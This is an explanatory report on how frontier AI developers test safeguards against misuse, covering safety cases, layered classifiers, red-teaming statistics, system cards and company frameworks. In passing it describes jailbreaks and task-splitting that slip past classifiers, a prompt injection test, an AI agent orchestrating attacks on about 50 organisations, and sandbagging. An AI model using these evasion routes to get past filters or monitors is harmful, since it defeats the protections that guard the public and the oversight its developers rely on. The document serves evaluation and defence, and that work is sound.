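# Testing whether the safeguards on frontier AI models work

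## What safeguards are, and how testing them differs from measuring capabilities

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Most are large language models, like those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Their knowledge of viruses and computer networks helps vaccine researchers and network engineers, but it can also help someone start an epidemic or break into a power company. A safeguard is a measure that keeps people from using a model's dangerous abilities to cause harm. It can be part of the model, the software around it, or the rules on who gets access.

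A capability evaluation tests what a model can do when someone tries to bring out its full ability. A safeguard evaluation tests how well safeguards stop a specified attacker from obtaining specified harmful help. The *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, places capability tests before safeguards are added, when the model is at its most powerful. Safeguard tests come afterwards, and again whenever the developer trains the model further, gives it a new tool or builds it into a larger product.

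### Two arguments for releasing a model

A developer can justify releasing a model by showing that it lacks a dangerous ability, or by accepting that it may have the ability and showing that safeguards block its misuse. Either argument, written out in full, is a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system's risk stays below a stated level in a stated use. Six British industries already used such documents when *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) adapted them to AI.

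The first defence is an inability argument. A team works out how users could cause a catastrophe with the model if nothing restrained it. The team then designs proxy tasks, chosen so that a model that fails them could not carry out the real plan. Developers train the model on those tasks, and it still fails. If such training reliably brings out whatever ability the model has, and if the team thought of roughly what real attackers would think of, then the model could not cause the catastrophe even on an unmonitored server. The great attraction of this argument is that it doesn't depend on filters, accounts or anyone's vigilance.

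OpenAI explained in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its rules for handling severe risks, that its "models' own limitations" had so far given it confidence in its releases, but that it was close to having systems for which those limitations would not be enough. The framework therefore provides for a Capabilities Report, which covers what the model can do, and a Safeguards Report, which covers how severe harm could come about, the measures against each route to harm, how well those measures work and how much risk remains. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August 2026 that the company was rewriting the framework after its Astra model neared the critical threshold for cyber ability, so these details describe the April 2025 version.

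Once a model has a dangerous capability, the developer has to base its case for safety on safeguards. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) start with an imaginary assistant that would give people meaningful uplift if it had no safeguards. Uplift is how much a model raises a person's chance of causing a given harm, compared with using other means. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) uses existing public tools as the baseline. The imaginary developer tries to show that safeguards reduce the actual risk to that of a less capable model without safeguards.

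The 2024 paper by Clymer and colleagues divides this second defence into two arguments. Outside measures such as monitoring support a "control" argument, which *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) summarises as the claim that a system is "not capable of X, given existing safeguards". A model's own resistance to manipulation supports a "trustworthiness" argument, which is that the model could help an attacker but reliably declines. A chat product normally relies on both, and for misuse it makes little practical difference which one a developer invokes, because an attacker has to get past both the refusals and the filters.

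### Kinds of safeguard

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests frontier models. Its *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out a five-step process for evaluating safeguards, which includes sorting them by what they do.

- **System safeguards** stop a person who already has access from getting harmful behaviour out of the system. Refusal training, which teaches the model to decline dangerous requests, is the plainest case.
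- **Access safeguards** keep the wrong people from reaching the system at all, as when a developer checks a customer's identity before opening an account.
- **Maintenance safeguards** keep the other two working over time. A developer might pay outsiders who report a way round its filters, then use the reports to repair them.

AISI leaves protection against theft of the model itself outside this scheme.

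Some measures do not fit this division well. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) includes removing dangerous material from a model's training data, which weakens the ability itself instead of restricting its use. If the removal worked completely, the developer could return to an inability argument and use a capability test to show that the model lacks the ability. The Forum doubts that removal works completely, because a user can supply the missing knowledge in the conversation or restore it through further training, and a model may piece together a dangerous skill from harmless sources.

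The safeguards a developer can use also depend on how it releases the model. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, largely lack the protections developers add at deployment. That leaves any safeguards trained into the weights, and the Frontier Model Forum cites research in which a few dozen harmful examples were sometimes enough to undo them.

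### One request, layer by layer

A user with no scientific training might ask a chat assistant for help with a biological weapon. In this example, the assistant has the protections that Clymer and colleagues give their imaginary developer.

The user first needs an account, and the developer checks their identity. The check deters some people and makes it harder for banned users to register again under another name. It fails when someone uses another person's identity, and the Frontier Model Forum lists stolen identities as a known weakness in a survey of safeguards for biology. Anthropic has also seen misuse of business accounts through stolen or misappropriated company credentials, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026).

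Next, an input classifier, a separate program that is often itself a language model, scores how dangerous the request is. If the score is too high, the classifier blocks and logs the request. A user who splits the task into steps that each look harmless, or spreads the steps over several accounts, may never trigger the classifier.

If a harmful request gets through to the model, refusal training should make the model decline it. The typical failure at this stage is a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards should block. Refusal training changes only how the model responds and doesn't remove its knowledge, so a reworded request can still draw that knowledge out.

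If the model answers, an output classifier examines the request and the answer together before the user sees anything. It may catch a disguised request that the input classifier missed, because the answer may be openly harmful. Like any classifier, it may have blind spots, or its developers may have drawn the line between permitted and forbidden content in the wrong place. It also shares the input classifier's trouble with exchanges that are harmless individually but harmful in combination.

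The last layer is later review. Automated systems, and sometimes people, check stored conversations for patterns that don't show in any single exchange. The developer can then suspend the account, ban the user or report the matter to the police. This layer can catch a user who splits a task into pieces. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) describes an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which an AI agent handed attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. A filter that checks one request at a time is unlikely to detect such an operation.

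Review requires records, though, and many corporate customers had contracts under which Anthropic analysed and then discarded their conversations. The company ended that arrangement for its most capable models, starting with Fable 5, and began to keep data for 30 days. After customers in regulated industries objected, it offered a version in which the records stay in the customer's own cloud storage and the alerts go to the customer's security staff, with nobody at Anthropic reading them. Whether such a safeguard works then depends partly on how the customer staffs its alert queue. The user may also have the answer before any review happens, so a developer can claim at most what OpenAI claims for usage monitoring, that it can catch malicious users before the harm reaches an unacceptable scale.

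Layers of safeguards help because an attacker has to get past all of them. If three filters each missed one harmful request in ten, and their misses were unrelated, only one request in a thousand would pass all three. But it is doubtful that the misses are unrelated, because a disguise that deceives one filter may deceive another for the same reason, particularly if the developer trained both on similar examples. The true figure could then be much closer to one in ten, and testers can only find it by testing the layers together.

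### What a success proves and what a failure leaves open

In a capability test, evaluators look for any combination of prompts, tools and extra training under which the model performs the task. In a safeguard test, they look for any series of inputs, within a given attacker's means, that leads the system to give the harmful help. One example is enough to prove that the model has the capability or that the safeguard can fail. Developers hope that testers find no such example, but that result depends on how hard the testers looked.

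Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, give an example from cybersecurity. In the first published results of one benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a certain class of software flaw. Another project then gave the same model better supporting software, and the model exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% when it could try repeatedly. The first result was therefore far below the limit of what the model could do.

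Sources disagree about whether capability testing can find the upper bound of a model's dangerous abilities. The Frontier Model Forum describes finding it as the purpose of a maximal capability evaluation. Barnett and Thiergart deny that any evaluation can do so, and OpenAI treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on what may emerge in real use. Barnett and Thiergart are right on the logic, because no test result can prove that testers have reached the upper bound, though it makes sense as a goal.

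A red team searches for flaws in a safeguard. Its members are paid or otherwise rewarded for defeating the safeguard so that the developer can fix it. If a red team makes 300 independent attempts and none succeeds, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the success rate per attempt is below about 1%. But if the rate is exactly 1%, a real attacker who also makes 300 attempts has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Even this figure understates the risk, because the calculation treats the attempts as random draws, whereas an attacker learns from each refusal.

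The number of attackers matters as much as their persistence. Clymer and colleagues warned in a 2024 paper that evaluators may put less effort into finding jailbreaks than users collectively will after release. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* mentions a large competition whose entrants found over 60,000 exploits against the guardrails of 19 AI systems already in public use. The total doesn't show how serious each exploit was or how many were variants of one another.

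Failure to break a safeguard is informative only if the testers are at least as capable as the attackers they stand in for. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators can outdo amateurs but might not match a state. Testers therefore have to specify the threat actor, meaning the kind of attacker the safeguard should stop, by skill, money, time and access. The novice in the 2025 safety case by Clymer and colleagues, for example, has little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. If a more capable red team fails to break the safeguard, that is some evidence that such novices would fail too, but very little evidence that a well-funded laboratory would.

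One successful attack shows little about the size of the problem, so evaluators also measure how often attacks succeed. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests, or of attempts, that yield a harmful answer, and the choice of denominator can change the figure tenfold. If a team tries each of 100 requests ten times, and 20 of the requests yield one harmful answer each, the rate is 20% by request and 2% by attempt. Evaluators use a separate figure for universal jailbreaks, which work on most harmful requests in a domain, so the attacker doesn't have to start over with each question. Each study sets its own cut-off for "most". The definition in the 2025 safety case is stricter than many readers would expect because it requires the answers to be the same as the unprotected model's.

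A grader, which can be a person or a model, judges whether an answer amounts to harmful help. In the 2025 safety case, the grader scores answers from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the answer the model gives with its safeguards off). The scale matters because an attack can get past the filters and still produce a vague or wrong answer. It also links safeguard testing to capability measurement, because the grader needs the unprotected model's answer for comparison.

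Getting past a model's safeguards may not help an attacker do anything they couldn't already do. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to Fable 5, after reports that Amazon researchers had got round its safeguards and made it perform cybersecurity tasks it should have refused. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone until 1 July. According to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, Anthropic replied that other deployed models could already do what the researchers had demonstrated, and more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders agreed. The bypass proved that the safeguard could fail, but measuring whether it gave anyone uplift requires comparing people who have the model with people who have only the alternatives.

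### What is peculiar to safeguards

In most capability tests, the ability being measured doesn't change in response to the test. Asking a model a chemistry question, for example, doesn't make it better at chemistry. (Researchers do worry about sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms, which would make capability testing adversarial too.) Safeguards, by contrast, face attackers who change tactics after every refusal, open new accounts and borrow from other attackers. Developers also update the safeguards in response. In the 2025 safety case, the developer retrains the model and the classifiers every 24 hours on newly discovered jailbreaks, and buys jailbreaks on the black market once their price falls to something a novice might pay. An attack success rate therefore describes how attacks and safeguards compared at the time of the test, and readers need to know which attacks the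 testers tried and whether the testers could adapt them.

Safeguard tests also have to cover more than the model. RUSI (2026), a British defence think tank, distinguishes a model (the trained network with its weights) from a system (the product someone builds with it). Capability evaluators mostly want the bare model, or a version that doesn't refuse, with good tools attached. Safeguard evaluators need the product, and one model can be several products. A developer may offer it in a chat app, through an API (a connection for other companies' software) and in a programme for vetted scientists who face fewer restrictions. Each of these is a deployment configuration with its own safeguards, and a good result for the chat app is no evidence about the API if the API lacks the same filters. The Frontier Model Forum recommends testing components individually to find out which is weak, and in combination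 because components that work alone can fail together.

A system that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero, but it is useless. Making a filter stricter usually produces more false positives, which for a safeguard are harmless requests that it blocks, such as ordinary medical questions. Because harmful requests are rare, even a low false positive rate can block far more harmless requests than harmful ones. If 100 of a million requests are harmful, a filter that catches 95 of them and blocks 0.5% of the rest stops about 5,000 harmless requests, more than fifty for every harmful one it stops. Graders also have false positives, which are harmless answers that they count as successful attacks, and these make a safeguard look worse than it is. Safeguards also use computing power; Constantin puts the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. To choose a setting, a developer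 needs to know about blocked harmless requests and computing overhead as well as the attacks stopped.

Finally, safeguard results go out of date. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* attributes this to new methods of evasion appearing after release and more people trying them. A reassuring capability result can go out of date too, because outside developments can bring out new capabilities. The Institute counts among these new agent frameworks, which are software that lets a model carry out long tasks. But a model that has completed a dangerous task can still complete it next year with the same weights and tools, so a positive capability result remains valid. A safeguard result can change in either direction within a month, because the developer may fix the weakness an attack relied on, or somebody may post online a new way past a filter that had held. A safeguard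 result therefore needs to include the date and the exact configuration tested.

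## How much safeguard testing developers do, and why it lags behind capability measurement

Critics often say that AI developers measure their models' abilities carefully but hardly test the safeguards. Until spring 2025, developers could answer that their models lacked dangerous abilities and so did not depend on safeguards. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) describes how that changed within about three months. Anthropic said in May that Claude Opus 4 might have dangerous biological abilities. OpenAI said the same of ChatGPT Agent in July, and Google DeepMind said it of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think in August. xAI released Grok 4 in July but did not announce until August that the model needed safeguards for such abilities. From then on, all four companies were offering models whose safety depended partly on safeguards working.

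### What OpenAI reports about Astra

The main public evidence is the system card, a document in which a developer describes its tests of a new model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) rates the model "High" for biology and chemistry under the company's Preparedness Framework, and "Critical", the top level, for cybersecurity. A High rating requires OpenAI to have safeguards in place before release, and a Critical rating requires them during development too. GPT-6 Cyber, a newer model, is also rated Critical, but CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that only vetted customers can use it.

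The capability half of the card is extensive. OpenAI names 21 evaluations of dangerous abilities: ten in biology (two of which it is retiring), six in cybersecurity and five in AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to do AI research. It describes most of them in enough detail for a reader to judge them. One consists of 322 virology questions that specialists wrote and reviewed. When 36 virologists answered such questions, only about a fifth of them scored above 31%, which OpenAI took as its warning level. Astra scored 56%. OpenAI's experts also supervised Astra while it attacked a real browser and a real operating system in a laboratory, and two outside organisations ran their own tests. One of them, the security firm Irregular, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 realistic hacking challenges, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

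OpenAI even corrects its capability scores for the effect of the safeguards. Astra scored 63% on a 60-question test of hands-on laboratory knowledge, below the expert mark of 80%. But it had refused to answer many of the questions, and when OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90%. Astra's real ability lies somewhere between the two figures, so the lower score alone could wrongly suggest that it falls short of the expert mark. OpenAI also used a "helpful-only" version, which does not refuse, for its hardest biology tests.

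To test its safeguards, OpenAI sorts biology requests into severe, dual-use (useful for both research and weapons) and benign. Astra responded safely to 99.8% of severe requests, up from 94.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and to 97.0% of dual-use requests, up from 91.1%. But its false positives doubled from 1.1% to 2.2% of benign requests. OpenAI calls this a slight regression, but it matters more than its size suggests because benign requests are much more common than harmful ones.

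These biology scores come with less detail than the virology test. OpenAI says the prompts came from synthetic data, red-teaming and real use, but not how many there were. The number matters because a score of 99.8% could mean one failure in 500 prompts, which would be consistent with a true failure rate of up to a little over 1%, or ten failures in 5,000, which would put the rate below about 0.4%.

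OpenAI ran two kinds of jailbreak test on the Astra model alone, with the classifiers switched off. The first used a fixed set of prompts that other AI models had written to jailbreak earlier GPT models. In the second, an automated attacker held a conversation with Astra and adjusted its approach based on the answers. Astra passed the second test only if it withheld harmful help in every one of the attacker's attempts.

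In a separate post about Astra, OpenAI says the model refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Part of the improvement may come from the choice of prompts. OpenAI warns in the system card that older models were bound to do badly on its fixed set because attackers had designed the prompts to beat them. To check that Astra had not simply learned to recognise its training attacks, OpenAI took half the fixed prompts from an attacker model it had kept out of training. Neither test measures the chance that a real attacker would succeed, since a real attacker would also face the classifiers.

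OpenAI did test the other layers. It measured end to end how well its monitoring system flags dangerous conversations, and it attacked the biological and cyber safeguards with both known jailbreaks and adaptive methods. The card includes a summary of a longer Safeguards Report, which OpenAI keeps private partly because it could help attackers.

The card reports that Astra, under its standard safeguards, completed 2.4% of tasks that asked it to prove a software flaw was exploitable. Under Daybreak Blue, an access programme for people who defend computer systems, it completed 92%. Saying that Astra refuses such requests would therefore be correct for the standard safeguards but badly wrong for Daybreak Blue.

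Most of the reported outside testing concerns capabilities. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, examined two versions of Astra with safeguards as well as versions without them, but OpenAI's capability chapter gives only capability scores from this work. Another outside tester, Gray Swan, measured prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a web page or document take over an AI agent. Given 15 attempts per scenario, its attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Astra and 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. These results measure protection against third parties who try to turn the agent against its user, and are little evidence of whether the user could misuse the model.

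### The other developers

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) reports that Anthropic's system card for Claude 4 ran to 122 pages, with 36 on frontier risk evaluations and two on evaluations by outsiders. Anthropic also published a separate 25-page report on the safeguards it requires for models at AI Safety Level 3, the tier in which it had placed Claude Opus 4. Page counts are a crude measure, but they show that Anthropic did not ignore the subject. Stein-Perlman thought Anthropic's evidence was the best of the four companies', followed by OpenAI's. In his view, both had published decent evidence that their safeguards were fairly robust and a reasonable plan built around classifiers, but neither had a complete safety case. For some companies, he was also unsure whether safeguards that looked adequate were always switched on.

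He was harsher about Google DeepMind, whose report on Gemini 2.5 Deep Think included almost nothing about safeguards, not even whether the classifiers blocked harmful answers. Google later published the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), which is devoted to severe risks, and Google DeepMind says that such reports contain its full evaluation results and mitigation plans. A reader, apparently commenting on the newsletter thezvi, complained that the Gemini 3 documents did not name Google's outside testers. The source is weak, but the point is sound, since a tester whom nobody can identify cannot confirm or correct what a company reports.

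xAI gave numbers for Grok 4. The model answered 0% of harmful requests by default and 1% with a jailbreak, before any filters. Stein-Perlman called the claims dubious, because the model did not refuse direct questions about making a nerve agent, though he allowed that xAI might have drawn its safeguards narrowly on purpose. The 1% also depends entirely on which jailbreak xAI tried. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) at least has a place for both subjects: one part covers how the model behaves when people try to misuse it, and another covers its dual-use capabilities.

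Meta has changed its practice too. Fortune reported that AI safety experts criticised the model card for Llama 4, which was about as short as the one Google had just published for Gemini 2.5 Pro. For its newer model, Muse Spark, Meta published a Safety & Preparedness Report. Samadi's *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* examines this report among others and proposes a useful test for all of them: an outside reader should be able to trace a measured behaviour to a safety claim, then to the safeguards, and finally to the remaining risk. A reader can follow some of these steps for Astra, but OpenAI's conclusion that the safeguards suffice rests partly on the private report.

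| Developer | On capabilities | On safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra (September 2026): 21 named evaluations, expert-led attacks, tests by SecureBio and Irregular | Same card: 99.8% safe on severe biology requests, 2.2% of benign ones refused; separate post: 91.5% of cyber jailbreak requests refused by the model alone |
| Anthropic | Claude 4 (May 2025): 36 pages on frontier risk evaluations | Separate 25-page report; "decent evidence" of robustness, according to Stein-Perlman |
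| Google | Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025): report covers four risk domains, and misalignment on an exploratory basis | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think (August 2025): almost no information, according to Stein-Perlman |
| xAI | Grok 4.20 (April 2026): assessment covers weapons of mass destruction, cybersecurity and manipulation | Grok 4 (2025): 0% of harmful requests answered by default, 1% with a jailbreak |

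The documents are more than a year apart, so the table does not rank the companies as they stand now.

### What the companies have promised

A company's system card describes what it did for one model, while its safety framework sets out what it commits to do for every model. Reviewers have compared the frameworks more systematically than the system cards. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. A company that adopted the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 54%.

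The grades for safeguards against misuse are low even by that standard. The graders looked for a measurable target, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%, and no company scored above 10%. No company scored above 25% on evidence that its safeguards meet the target it had set. Only OpenAI and the Emirati company G42 described any process for external checking, and both left it to their own discretion. Meta promised to stress-test safeguards, but only for models that it was not considering for external release, which are the ones outsiders have the least chance to attack.

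Companies scored higher on capability testing, though unevenly. OpenAI scored 90% for explaining how it draws out a model's full abilities, and Anthropic and Microsoft scored 75%, while five companies scored 0%. Anthropic scored 100% for saying how often it would repeat the tests, but seven of the twelve companies scored 10% or less. Eight scored 10% or less for giving numerical capability thresholds, since most wrote of "meaningful uplift" without saying how much is meaningful. The leading companies had made much firmer promises about capability tests than about safeguard tests, and many of the others had promised little about either.

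These grades measure written commitments, as Stelling and colleagues acknowledge, and a company may do more or less than it has written down. Some of the documents have also changed since they were graded. Anthropic replaced its framework in February 2026, and Google updated its own in April.

In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, compared the same twelve companies without grading them. All twelve policies include safeguards at deployment, nine include capability thresholds, and seven commit the company to drawing out a model's full abilities when testing it. But METR's list of nine common elements has an entry for thorough capability testing and none for testing safeguards by attacking them. Some companies do promise such attacks, so the omission partly reflects METR's choice of headings.

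The International AI Safety Report 2026, which more than 100 experts helped to prepare, similarly found that the frameworks' effectiveness remains uncertain and that outside assessments of compliance are still limited, according to Gallagher's summary in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*.

The claim that developers rarely test safeguards is no longer literally true of biology safeguards at Anthropic and OpenAI, or of cybersecurity safeguards at OpenAI. Google and xAI say they have safeguards, but the evidence Stein-Perlman found in 2025 was too thin to show whether those safeguards work. The claim still seems fair for most other companies with frameworks, at least judging by their written commitments. In August 2025 Stein-Perlman thought that companies other than Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were doing "basically nothing on safety". Companies may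 also have run unpublished tests, which outsiders cannot count.

### A reporting standard for one side only

Since 2025 developers have had detailed guidance on how to report capability tests. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies, and drew up a checklist for chemical and biological benchmarks, together with a three-page template. The checklist asks a developer to report, among other things:

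- what threat the test bears on, and which results would establish or rule out the dangerous ability;
- how many questions there were, how graders marked them and how often human graders agreed;
- which version of the model the developer tested, with which safeguards active;
- how uncertain the score is, and how people performed on the same test;
- what evidence would overturn the conclusion, and how long the team had to interpret the results before release.

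STREAM addresses the quality of the report but not of the test, so a developer could report a poor test perfectly. It also covers safeguards only as a complication in capability testing. McCaslin and colleagues warn that testing only the version with safeguards may make a model look less dangerous than it will be once somebody finds a jailbreak. They expect the standard to extend easily to capability tests in other fields, such as cybersecurity.

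Much of the checklist would carry over to safeguards, because the number of prompts, the grading method and the uncertainty matter just as much for a refusal rate as for a virology score. A safeguard standard would also need entries for the attackers' skill, time and budget, whether they could adapt, and which safeguard layers were switched on. An expert baseline has no obvious equivalent, because the natural comparison is with the attacks a safeguard will face, which nobody can sample in advance.

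### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

Companies and critics also disagree about which safeguards a given test result requires. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and treated it as its first model with High cyber capability. The Midas Project, a group that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies and breaches of them, complained that this rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, which are measures to contain a model that acts against its instructions. According to Gallagher, OpenAI wrote in the introduction to its safety report that it was activating the associated safeguards, but acknowledged on page 29 that the measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

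OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". It said it had meant to require misalignment safeguards only for a model that could also act autonomously over long periods, and that it had no robust way to measure that ability. Two outside commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler, concluded that the wording was not ambiguous. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a party to the dispute, and her account gives OpenAI's side only briefly.

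The dispute is about which safeguards OpenAI was required to apply to GPT-5.3-Codex, so it does not show that the model's safeguards were weak. On OpenAI's reading, though, the lack of a capability test determined what was required. If a safeguard is required only once a model shows a certain ability, and the company cannot measure that ability, the requirement may never take effect. No independent body had the authority to decide, before release, which safeguards were required.

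### Why safeguard testing lags

The best-documented cause of the lag is the structure of developers' frameworks. In Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the first step is to identify dangerous levels of capability, the second is to detect when a model reaches them, and the third is to prepare mitigations. Amazon commits to applying safeguards when evaluations show that a model has crossed a threshold. Every new model therefore needs a capability test, but it needs a safeguard test only if it reaches the threshold. The Astra card, for example, reports that OpenAI ran five evaluations of AI self-improvement, found the model below the High threshold, and designed its Preparedness safeguards only for biology, chemistry and cybersecurity.

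The timing also fits the idea that capability thresholds prompt safeguard work. Detailed safeguard reports for biology appeared in 2025, once companies said that their models might be dangerous there, and OpenAI's work on cyber safeguards expanded as its models reached the High and then the Critical threshold in 2026. But thresholds don't fully explain how much companies publish. By August 2025 Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both acknowledged possible biological dangers, yet Anthropic published far more about its safeguards.

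A company also has a reason to conclude that its model falls below a threshold. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original framework, said that it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because crossing a threshold without the required safeguards would have meant a damaging slowdown while competitors carried on. He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements as a result. Stein-Perlman argues that companies' reports on the preceding generation of models did not support their claims that dangerous biological abilities were absent. Both points suggest that some safeguard testing started later than it should have, though neither proves that a company misjudged a model to avoid safeguard work.

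Safeguard testing also lacks an agreed pass mark. OpenAI has warning levels, based on the scores of human experts, for its four tests of whether a model could help novices in biology. Setting these levels involves judgement, particularly for newer tests, where OpenAI asked 14 outside experts and still found a threshold difficult to set. But the levels give a team something to test against. Stelling and colleagues found that no company had set a proper numerical target for safeguards. GovAI, a research centre, has proposed a standard for what safeguards should achieve, but the industry has not agreed on one.

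It is harder to show that the missing pass mark causes the lack of testing. Companies could instead be unable to choose a number because they have too few test results. They may also prefer not to have one. According to Gallagher, xAI stated in August 2025 that it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a certain benchmark. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, and explained that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. The limit concerned honesty, not misuse, but the example shows that when a company publishes a number, anyone can see if a model misses it.

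Fear of helping attackers limits what companies publish. OpenAI gives it as a reason for keeping the full Safeguards Report private. It also withholds the details of the three biological scenarios it uses to test its safeguards, though it showed them to selected third parties. This fear explains why companies report little about their safeguard tests much better than it explains why they do little testing, because a company can run a test without publishing it. Capability tests also produce sensitive details, but companies can leave these out and still report results. OpenAI didn't name the software that Astra broke into during its capability tests, but it did report how long the attacks took. For capability reports, McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the developer give the sensitive details to an independent body, which then states publicly what it found. The same approach would work for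 safeguard reports.

Cost may explain why safeguard testing lags, but the evidence is mixed. Once a team has written 322 virology questions, it can put them to every new model for little more than the cost of computing. Safeguard tests need people who can think of new attacks, and their best attacks lose value once the developer fixes the flaw. The UK AI Security Institute, for instance, relies on skilled attackers and records how long they need. Yet good capability tests aren't cheap either. OpenAI used 19 scientists with doctorates to set the baseline for one biology test and 12 for another, and its newest biology tests rely on unpublished experimental data from outside collaborators. Capability tests can also become less useful over time. OpenAI thinks that two of its four novice-level biology tests may no longer distinguish between strong models. Automated attackers have made routine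 safeguard testing cheaper, but there is still a shortage of people who can find the flaws that automated attackers miss.

Commercial explanations for the lag are reasonable but conjectural. A capability test often measures something that the company wants to improve or sell. OpenAI's self-improvement tests, for example, include repairing real faults in its own research experiments and writing efficient code for its own hardware. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Cyber, it announced that researchers had used the model to find 81 serious flaws in the Firefox browser, which is both evidence of danger and advertising for the product. A refusal rate has no such commercial use, but a false positive rate does, because customers complain when a safeguard blocks legitimate work. OpenAI's tests of whether cyber defenders can get their work done with Astra fit this pattern. These examples don't prove that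 product research determines the testing budget, and no developer has said that it does.

Developers may also test safeguards less because they give other risks priority. Stein-Perlman himself considers misuse through a company's own service a smaller problem than model theft or models that pursue their own goals. He thinks developers largely know how to prevent such misuse and could stop offering a model widely if the danger became obvious. A safety team that agreed with him might reasonably work on other risks instead. His argument assumes that somebody would notice serious misuse before it became catastrophic, which depends on monitoring that also needs testing.

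The last conjecture is that companies hold back safeguard results because the results are embarrassing. A poor safeguard score suggests that the company was careless, whereas a poor capability score only makes the model look harmless. There is some evidence against this conjecture, since OpenAI published GPT-5.6 Sol's 59% refusal rate and said that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. But OpenAI published the 59% alongside a much better figure for the newer model, and only the company knows which results it left out. Independent testers could provide a check, although companies' terms of service can expose them to legal risk. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names four organisations that will examine the company's alignment work, safeguards and monitoring from the inside: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. If they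 can publish unfavourable findings about the safeguards, readers will be able to compare these with OpenAI's own reports.

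## Stating what a safeguard must achieve before testing it

Without a pass mark, a developer can present almost any test result as good news. Suppose a red team attacks a filter that should block hacking requests. If the team finds no jailbreak, the developer can say the filter held. If it finds one, the developer can argue that monitoring would have caught a real attacker who used it. If it finds twenty, the developer can fix them all and announce that the filter is now stronger. Each claim may be true, but no result could count as failure because nobody decided before the test what failure would be.

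OpenAI's April 2025 framework has this gap, although it is more careful than most. As Stelling and colleagues quote it, OpenAI promises to find a way to measure each safeguard and to set an "efficacy threshold" for it. But the safeguards as a whole must only "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Nobody can tell from that phrase whether the safeguards pass or fail if a jailbreak takes forty hours to find.

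### From a policy to a claim that can fail

In the AI Security Institute's five-step process, developers first state what their safeguards must achieve. The Institute's example starts from a typical usage policy that bans users from using the model for malicious cyberattacks. This rule applies only to users, so a model that helped every criminal who asked would not violate it. The Institute therefore turns the policy into a requirement that safeguards prevent users from using the model for such attacks.

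Now the safeguards can fail, but the requirement is too strict to be useful. A single success by a single expert would break it, so in practice a developer would fall back on some softer version that it never wrote down. The Institute advises developers to add the threat actors they have in mind and any assumptions they make. An imaginary developer might end up with this claim:

> In the chat app, with the safeguards running on 1 October, none of ten testers will get usable answers to 16 or more of the 20 requests that a ransomware attack on a hospital requires. Each tester has an undergraduate's knowledge of hacking and works alone for 80 hours with a budget of $10,000.

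(Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays.) The attacker combines two descriptions quoted in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, James Zhang's master's project at Tsinghua University. Amazon's safety policy describes a "moderately skilled actor" with an undergraduate-level understanding of hacking, and the research organisation RAND describes a lone professional with a few weeks and up to $10,000. Specialists in cyberattacks would work out what such a person would need to ask, then write the 20 requests.

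The claim must also state the number of testers. If each tester has a 10% chance of defeating the safeguard, ten testers will all fail about 35% of the time, but three will all fail about 73% of the time. A developer who could choose the number afterwards could make a pass more likely by hiring fewer testers. The claim should also state whether testers may use jailbreaks they find online, and whether the developer may fix flaws during the test.

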